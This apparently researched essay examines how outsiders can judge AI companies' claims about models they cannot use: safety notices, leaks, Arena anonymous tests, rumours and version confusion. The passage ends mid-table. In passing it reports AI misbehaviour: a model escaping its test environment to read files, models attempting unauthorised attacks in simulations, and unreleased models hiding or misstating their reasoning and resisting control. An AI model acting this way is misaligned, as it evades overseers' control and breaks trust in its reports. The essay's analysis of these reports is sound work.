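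Reliability on ordinary work is even harder to infer. Claude's 650 failures at the Riemann hypothesis were tolerable because it could test its ideas and discard the bad ones. Somebody who asks a model to summarise a contract usually gets one answer and has no proof checker for it. A model that is right one time in twenty could therefore be very valuable to a mathematician but useless to a lawyer. A proof also doesn't show how safe a model is. OpenAI paused internal use of the unit distance model, for example.

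### Are these posts advertising?

Companies choose which results to announce, and they have little reason to publicise the problems their models couldn't solve. The Decoder thought OpenAI had timed its Olympiad announcement to respond to the public models' poor scores on MathArena. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI also solicited the companion paper on the unit distance proof. OpenAI quoted several mathematicians' praise in its own post.

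The usual reply is that a theorem is true or false whatever the company's motive for publishing it. If OpenAI's proof had contained a mistake, Litt could have found it, and marketing could not have fixed it. The companion paper also included reservations as well as praise. Bloom wrote that some mathematicians might be disappointed by how little the counterexample taught them, since it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Gowers said it was "a big relief" to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. Maynard praised Anthropic for avoiding hype in August and crediting the mathematicians whose work Claude had used.

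This reply is convincing about the mathematics, but companies usually claim more than the theorem. In its May post, OpenAI also said that the abilities behind the proof would be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. That may well be right, but outsiders couldn't check it by reading the proof, and most couldn't try the model.

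## Safety notices and risk reports about models outsiders cannot use

A company often can't publish all its evidence that a model is dangerous, as it could with a proof. If a model finds a way to break into a popular browser, publishing the details before the browser's makers fix the flaw would help attackers. Outsiders usually get a description of the danger, perhaps some test scores, and a promise of more information later. AI companies were already publishing warnings like this in 2019.

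### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it wouldn't release this version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead. OpenAI said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment.

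MIT Technology Review reported six months later that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Most of them couldn't test the full model. OpenAI had published samples of the model's writing, but had picked them by hand and admitted that it usually took a few tries to get a good one. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable.

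OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from three of them.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | None given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

People found text from the full GPT-2 model only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Withholding it also achieved less over time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

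OpenAI released the full model in November and said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company didn't think was accurate enough to rely on alone. The ability OpenAI feared was therefore partly real, but nine months had passed without clear signs of harm. This doesn't prove that the caution was unnecessary. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat, and nobody can tell what would have happened if it had released everything in February.

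### Mythos Preview and its limited release

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was much more specific. It concerned *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, Anthropic announced that the model had found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to chosen partners, mainly through Project Glasswing.

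In April 2026 most people couldn't use Mythos Preview and had only Anthropic's documents about it, whereas anyone could experiment with a small version of GPT-2 from the first day in 2019. The documents included a system card and a risk report on whether the model might misuse its access inside the company, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe the model had dangerous goals of its own.

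hugobowne's *Overview*, an online guide to the system card, describes Mythos Preview as both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. (A model is *aligned* if it behaves as its developers intend.) Both can be true because a model that misbehaves less often can still be riskier if people give it harder jobs and more access, where each failure can do more damage.

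Readers had few ways to catch mistakes in these documents. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. An outsider who had never used Mythos Preview would have struggled to notice the error.

### Astra and the words "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's 7 August notice about Astra was only about a page long. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which is for models that can break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

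OpenAI could treat Astra as possibly Critical without believing that it was. Suppose that stricter security costs $50 million, and that using a Critical model without it would cause $1 billion of damage on average. The extra security is worth buying if the chance that the model is Critical is above 5% ($50 million divided by $1 billion). A company that reasons this way takes the same precautions at 10% as at 90%, and in both cases it can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" that the model is Critical. OpenAI gave no probability, so readers couldn't tell which figure was closer to its view.

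At least one news report left out OpenAI's uncertainty. In its 18 August post on pacing, OpenAI described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On the same day, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI didn't say this in its own posts until two weeks later.

OpenAI's first notice, on 7 August, mentioned a pause only in Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules. The 18 August post also disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. The post also revealed that the company's monitoring hadn't previously covered every training run in which models used tools. The government had heard more than the first notice told the public, since a White House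 official told Axios on 7 August that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In separate assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The benchmark results were for Astra with the extra access that OpenAI planned to give approved defenders, so they overstated what ordinary customers could do with it.

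OpenAI also published evidence for its claim that Astra is its most aligned model. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

### The report on Model 2

On 14 August, a week after the first Astra notice, Anthropic revealed in a 186-page risk report that it had a model, Model 2, more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff used Model 2 heavily, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic publishes such reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

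Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many tests, which is only about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guessed that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic didn't try to give it a wide range of general skills. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it.

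Anthropic had trouble measuring its models too, and said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed this change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, but until then a reader could easily have assumed that Model 2 was the reason.

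People also gave their own reasons why Anthropic wasn't releasing Model 2. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, stated that Anthropic was withholding the model because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The summary carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. But Anthropic had told Axios only that Model 2 was an exploratory version it didn't intend to release. Mowshowitz thought that the model might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up its competitors. Anthropic's explanation doesn't rule out any of these, since it doesn't cover why the company had decided in advance to keep the model internal.

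The report also covered events only up to 15 July, so it was a month out of date when it appeared. Mowshowitz noted that the trust helping to oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't.

### The charge that danger claims are marketing

Critics made the same accusation about Mythos Preview as about GPT-2. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted an expert who thought the model "smells overhyped". The expert didn't doubt some of the results but objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and didn't know how much people had helped it.

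Since a warning about a model's power also advertises it, how much the warning should persuade people depends on how likely the company would be to issue it if it weren't true. Let d be the chance, before any warning, that a model really is unusually dangerous. Let a be the chance that the company issues a warning if the model is dangerous, and b the chance that it does so if the model isn't. After a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is

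ad / (ad + b(1 − d))

Suppose d = 50% and a = 90%. If the company rarely exaggerates, so that b = 10%, a warning raises the chance from 50% to 90%. If it exaggerates often, so that b = 60%, a warning raises it only to 60%.

Sacrifices by the company should make b smaller. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview and shared it with partners who could contradict the company's claims. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But outsiders can't easily measure these sacrifices. A draft that leaked in March had described Mythos as expensive to run, so Anthropic may have lost less by limiting access than it seemed.

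Outsiders can get further by comparing the claims with later evidence.

### How the claims about Mythos Preview held up

Within weeks, the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, ran the first outside check of Mythos Preview by having it attack a simulation of a small, weakly defended company's network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and getting through 22 of the 32 steps on average. The institute called Mythos Preview a "step up", although cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

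Sceptics soon had evidence of their own. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level, on a network with no active defences. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe, so perhaps Mythos Preview wasn't so special. In May, early users told Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that such models still needed people to direct them. One user quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a smaller change: Mythos could find more flaws from a weaker prompt, which lowered the skill that a user needed. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities, as he wrote in *Have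 Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

The research group Epoch AI published the most thorough review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. It separates finding flaws from building attacks that exploit them, two skills that Anthropic had announced together.

Epoch's analysis supported the claim about exploiting flaws. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the older tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

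The claim about finding flaws was harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, but it could also reflect greater spending on the search, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. May's figure was about 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if the organisations had spent four times as much on looking for flaws, they would have found slightly fewer per dollar than before. Epoch didn't have the spending figures needed to separate the two effects.

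Epoch therefore looked at a case where people had already searched hard. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed. It thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though it hadn't found entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in giving fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, both of which save human experts a lot of time.

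The danger was real, but Anthropic's announcement made the improvement in finding flaws look more certain than later public evidence showed it to be.

### How the claims about Astra held up

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber abilities, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of tests that uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

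| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra was a significant advance, but they only partly support the Critical rating. The threshold for that rating is about well-protected systems, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, which are the hardest.

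Much stronger support came on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. Breaking into such a network is close to one of the two ways of reaching the Critical threshold, carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Only the results for GPT-6 Astra bear directly on OpenAI's August claim, since GPT-6.2 Astra was a later model.

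Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network in the test, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. A customer with the public version could not expect the same success against a real company. However, OpenAI was rating what the model could do, and testers have to switch off the safeguards to measure that.

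OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra was its "most aligned model to date" had weaker support. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests may still have been accurate, because a model can behave well in some situations and badly in others. But the claim was about Astra in general, and OpenAI had based it on tests it chose itself.

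### What outsiders could not have known at the time

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Epoch published its review 65 days later. An outsider couldn't have done the same work on the day of the announcement, even with access to the model, because some of the harder benchmarks that separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 weren't public yet. The sceptics who relied on the older tests were reasoning sensibly from the evidence they had.

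The institute's Zero Energy results came 116 days after the first Astra notice. On 7 August OpenAI was still investigating whether the model was Critical, so sceptics and believers were both guessing. Independent testers may never get a similar chance to repeat Anthropic's measurements of Model 2, because the company doesn't plan to launch it.

Companies can also report a model's success long before they report a problem with it. OpenAI announced its unit distance proof in May. Two months later, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused internal use of the same model because of unwanted behaviour, and had since restored limited access. In June, anyone judging the model from public information could take the proof into account but had no way of knowing about the pause.

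## Leaks, public traces and rumoured names

Outsiders often first learn of a model from a draft on a public server, its name in a partner's code or an employee who talks to a reporter. The company has much less control over these than over a proof or a safety notice, whose timing and wording it chooses. The evidence tends to be incomplete, and people guess at the rest.

### The Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026 Fortune revealed that Anthropic was testing a model more capable than any it had released. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, described a draft announcement that Anthropic had left publicly accessible. The company's blog software made uploaded files public by default, and nobody had changed the setting for many of them. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge researcher who examined the material at Fortune's request, found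 close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Anthropic blocked public access to the files after Fortune contacted it, and blamed "human error".

The leak was probably not a publicity stunt. The same store held a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and plans for a private retreat for European chief executives. A company staging a leak would have had good reason to leave those out.

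The draft was for a model called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had finished training. It also introduced "Capybara", a new tier of models above Opus, which had been the company's largest. Nolan thought that both names referred to the same model. The next day The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explained that two versions of the post had surfaced, identical except for the name. In the Capybara version, somebody had replaced "Mythos" in the title and the text but had missed the subtitle, which still announced Claude Mythos. Both versions also gave the same reason for the name, that it evoked "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas", which fits "Mythos" better than "Capybara".

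Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. A spokesperson called it "a step change" and the most capable model the company had built, and said a small group of early-access customers was already trying it. In the quoted statements, the spokesperson didn't confirm the model's name.

Twelve days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The draft had correctly given the name Mythos and the plan to let defenders of computer systems use the model first, but Anthropic dropped the name Capybara. The draft also said Anthropic would make the model much more efficient "before any general release", but Mythos Preview never had one. The claim that the model was "far ahead" of all others in cyber ability may have been true in March, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to it on several tests.

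A leaked draft is therefore strong evidence that a model exists and of what its maker plans to claim about it. It is weaker evidence of the model's name or release date, which may change before publication, and it doesn't show that the claims are true. Readers may trust a leaked document more because they weren't supposed to see it, but Anthropic had written this one for customers, so it was no more candid than other marketing.

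### Names in code, catalogues and bills

A company's partners often need a model's name before launch so that they can prepare their own software. On 16 October 2026, Microsoft updated the public code of Entity Framework Core, a tool for working with databases. According to 梦瑶 (2026), in *Anthropic和OpenAI新模型，被曝即将上线*, a Chinese roundup of posts on X, the update put the name "gpt-6.1-terra" into 18 files that control tests of AI models. In these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, an existing OpenAI model, would do the programming tasks and Terra would mark the results. OpenAI hadn't yet announced GPT-6.1 Terra, but ten days later it published the model's safety tests in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

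This is about as good as a public trace gets, because anyone can see what changed in a public code project and when. Microsoft also works closely with OpenAI, and its engineers would have had little use for a test that called a model by a name that didn't work. The roundup also passed on a rumour that Terra was a cheap alternative to Sol and might cost much less than the older GPT-5.6 Terra. That was also right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* lists a standard price 50% below that of either model.

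A name in a cloud catalogue looks just as official but is weaker evidence. In mid-October a developer reportedly found Claude Fable 5.5 listed for one American region in the catalogue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The entry was marked "Generally Available". It soon disappeared, and nobody established whether a customer could have used the model. Once an entry is removed, outsiders have only screenshots, and these can't show whether there was a working model, since somebody may have added the entry early under a provisional name, or by mistake.

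A billing record would in principle be better evidence. Cloud companies normally charge for a model only after somebody has used it, so an unannounced name on an invoice probably means that somebody has run that model. But invoices are private, so everyone except the customer has to rely on a screenshot, which is easy to fake. The name could also be an internal label that the company never meant to use for a product.

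Users sometimes suspect that a company is testing a new model under an old one's name. 新智元's *Fable 5.5突袭上线！全网首测，真超级智能来了* (2026) collected posts from people who thought this was happening with Claude on 2 October. They asked the model, without web search, who "Tibo" was, the nickname of Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex. A developer who posts as JAZII found that Fable 5.1 confused Sottiaux with a French programmer when used through the API. In Claude Code, a model also labelled Fable 5.1 answered correctly.

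A newer model usually has more recent training data, so this was a sensible test. It gave some evidence that there were two models behind one label, although hidden instructions from the company could have supplied the same fact. The test couldn't reveal the new model's name. On 18 September the testers correctly called it Fable 5.2, but by October they were calling it Fable 5.5 because Anthropic had recently given that number to its Opus and Sonnet models.

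### Anonymous test models

The best-known place to find anonymous test models is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in May 2023 and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the model with score A is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

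A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

Willison (2024) quoted a rule from LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, allowing companies to test unreleased models "anonymously". LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* sets out the procedure. The site adds the model under a neutral label and collects votes until the model's rating settles or the company withdraws it. It then tells the company the result privately and removes the model.

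Visitors who notice an unfamiliar label can judge the model's answers for themselves, which most leaks don't allow. They may also guess the maker from the style. But they can't tell whether the company will ever release the model, and a release may be unlikely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million votes and other records covering 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Most of those versions could never have become products.

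Singh and colleagues' main complaint was that a company can inflate its model's score by submitting several versions and publishing only the best result. If a company submits 27 identical copies of one model, and luck typically moves each copy's score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Publishing only that score makes the model look better than an equally good one that another company submitted only once.

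To measure the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. They also ran a simulation, but reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so it is hard to know which figure to use. The researchers acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

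*The Leaderboard Illusion* also argued that private tests give a company useful data. When Cohere went from one version on Arena to three, its share of visitors' questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena disputed nearly all of this. It replied that the simulation depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked. Its own analysis found that a company that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. Arena said the two identical copies had scores within each other's margin of error, and that the training experiment had used a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, not by Arena's human voters. It also said that its policy had been public since March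 2024 and that any company could test several versions, as Cohere had done with nine.

New votes do cancel out luck, as Arena says, but a company that tries 27 versions also has a good chance of finding one that voters really prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies choose their best model. That is fair if customers then get the version that voters liked, but with Llama 4 they didn't. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site that the version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

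Arena's rules, last updated in April 2026, still let companies test as many versions as the site can handle and receive the results privately. If a company releases a model after an anonymous test, its score counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A company can also have a model listed openly just before launch if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks of the score, confirms in writing that the released model will be identical, and gives Arena access for at least 30 days. Arena removes the score if the company breaks any of these promises. Few other kinds of early disclosure come with a deadline. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three, but the current rules do neither.

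### How a rumour spreads

Once somebody notices an odd label or a new name, the news usually spreads through X. In a typical case described by Axios in August 2026, the first post might come from "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers and a good record on leaks. "Chubby", an account run by Kim Isenberg with more than 130,000 followers, repeats it. A well-known programmer or investor then speculates about Chubby's version, and other users join in. Some accounts do more of their own research. Tibor Blaho, for example, finds unreleased features by taking apart companies' software.

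Axios gave two examples from the same week. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a "Mythos 3". AI news accounts soon repeated his theory with siren emojis. About a day after Patel shared his theory, on a Tuesday, people began to suspect that Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5, "likely Fable 5.1", on some users' accounts.

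None of this repetition adds evidence. A reader who sees the same claim from leo, Chubby and three commentators has only one source, though it feels like five. The repetition can also spread beyond X and into other languages. The Chinese roundup that described Microsoft's code cited four posts on X as its references, one of them from Chubby's account. A reader who found both the article and Chubby's post might easily take each as confirmation of the other.

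### Eight rumours from August to November 2026

The table lists eight names that circulated before any official announcement. A name counts as right if the company later used it for a model, and as wrong if the company seems to have released the model under another name.

| Rumoured name | When it circulated | What happened | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | Anthropic released it on 1 September | Right |
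| Claude Mythos 2 | August | Anthropic has released nothing called this | Unresolved |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 September | Anthropic released it on 9 November | Right |
| Claude Fable 5.5 | 2 to 26 October | Anthropic's next Fable was 5.2 | Wrong |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16 October | OpenAI published its safety tests on 26 October | Right |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By 26 October | Anthropic was comparing its own model with it by 9 November | Right |
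| Gemini 4 Flash | By 26 October | No clear confirmation | Unresolved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Early November | OpenAI released it on 17 November | Right |

iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) give the release dates for the two Fable models. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2 Astra. 男子ハック's *Anthropic、新モデル「Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」を発表* (2026) includes programming results from Anthropic's launch, in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%.

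Five of the six resolved names (83%) were right. The six aren't a random sample of all such rumours, because rumours that spread widely are easier to find afterwards than those nobody repeated, and people may have dropped many bad ones quickly. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the true figure would run from about 36% to almost 100%.

The result also depends on how the rumours are counted. Fable 5.5 appears once in the table, but people reported seeing it on Claude's website, in the Azure catalogue and in the systems of large customers, reportedly including JPMorgan Chase and Meta. If those are three rumours, the record falls to five out of eight. They may not have been three independent mistakes, because once everybody expected a Fable 5.5, people who saw signs of a new Claude model would be likely to call it that. Anthropic may also have had a separate Fable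 5.5 that it hasn't released.

Some of the correct names were easy to guess. Almost anybody might have predicted a Fable 5.1 after Fable 5, and OpenAI already had a GPT-5.6 Terra and a GPT-6.1 Sol when GPT-6.1 Terra appeared in Microsoft's code. The name "Mythos" in March was much better evidence of inside knowledge, because an outsider wouldn't have guessed it by incrementing a version number.

Both unresolved names show how hard it can be to score a rumour. Patel may have meant Anthropic's internal Model 2, in which case he was partly right, but Anthropic has never said what it would call that model. The case for Gemini 4 Flash rested on the label "3.8-flash-router". The label is evidence about a Flash model, but the number 4 was a guess.

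The rumours were less useful for predicting release dates. The people who thought they had found Fable 5.5 on 2 October suggested that it might launch the following week, but Anthropic didn't release a new Fable for more than five weeks. Still, each of the five correct names became official within two months, and GPT-6.1 Terra took only ten days. When a specific name appears in several places, at least one of which can be checked, it is a fair sign that a company is preparing a launch but a poor basis for predicting the week.

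### What unnamed staff can establish

Employees can reveal fears within a company that don't show up in catalogues or code. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. According to the sources, some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

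Mills also pointed to events that were already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and reported that the "Claude" behind the proof was an unreleased research version.

In their quoted replies, neither company disputed having stronger unreleased models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

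Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there was a serious argument. A reporter can check where they work and compare their accounts, and so many people are unlikely to invent the same dispute. Their anonymity isn't suspicious, since employees who discuss confidential models with the press could lose their jobs.

It is much harder to generalise from two dozen sources to "many employees". Worried people have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones do, and Mills didn't say how many of the sources worked at each company. It is also unclear how many had seen the tests themselves. If ten people heard about a failed test at the same meeting, their accounts are good evidence that the meeting took place, but they count as only one source on the test itself. The headline on the page went further than the sources by describing models as "too powerful to ever release", while some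 insiders in the article thought the problem could be solved.

Anonymous testimony is weakest on the size of the gap, because "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 had looked small on one of Anthropic's measures and much larger on another. The sources may have been talking about newer and much stronger models, or describing a similar lead in more alarming words. Readers can't tell which without a model name or a score.

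Later events could test part of the account. If the employees who want to keep frontier models internal win the argument, OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to release fewer of their best models, or release them later. But a long wait for the next model could also result from a shortage of chips.

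## Which model is meant: codenames, version numbers and changed versions

Even a correct name may not identify a single model. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but not in Codex, so two customers discussing "GPT-5.6 Sol" that week could have been using different models without realising it. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, distinguishes the two versions by month, July and August.

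Versions with the same name can behave quite differently. The card also gives results for GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous ChatGPT model, and two updates to it. On deliberately difficult requests involving gore, the original followed OpenAI's rules 60% of the time, the May update 80% and the June update 83%. A fair complaint about the original could have been out of date by July, even though customers were still using a model called GPT-5.5 Instant.

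One model can also have two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numerical settings that training produces) and differ only in their safeguards. In the system card for both, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its closed test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A customer who searched for problems with "Fable 5.1" could easily miss this disclosure.

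### Codenames, labels and descriptions

Before release, a company can refer to a model by a codename, a neutral label or just a description. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned about Astra in August and launched it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Because OpenAI kept the codename, outsiders could easily connect the warning with the product. The codename became less precise when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a claim about "Astra" now needs a version number.

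The neutral label "Model 2" lets readers connect several facts about one model without learning its possible product name. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's August risk report also covered a Model 1, and both were successors to Mythos 5. These labels work well within one report, but if Anthropic released either model under a product name without mentioning the old label, readers wouldn't know which model in the report it was.

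A model is hardest to identify when the company only describes it, without giving a codename or version number. In August, Anthropic credited its result on the Riemann zeta function to "an unreleased research version of Claude". That could mean Model 2, which the company disclosed four days later, or any other unreleased Claude model.

### Two scores for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The preview included results on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported a month later that OpenAI had funded the test's development. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every other model on offer scored below 2%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.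 TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch AI then tested it and got a score of about 10%.

Gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes three possible causes suggested by Epoch. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools) or let the model compute for longer. Or it might have used different problems, since an earlier edition of FrontierMath had 180 and Epoch's had 290.

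The change in problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on the original 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included all of those 180, and the released o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%.

The model itself had also changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, reports in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that OpenAI confirmed this to them. ARC Prize had tested the preview in December and the released model in April, using the same set of hidden puzzles.

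| Test | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
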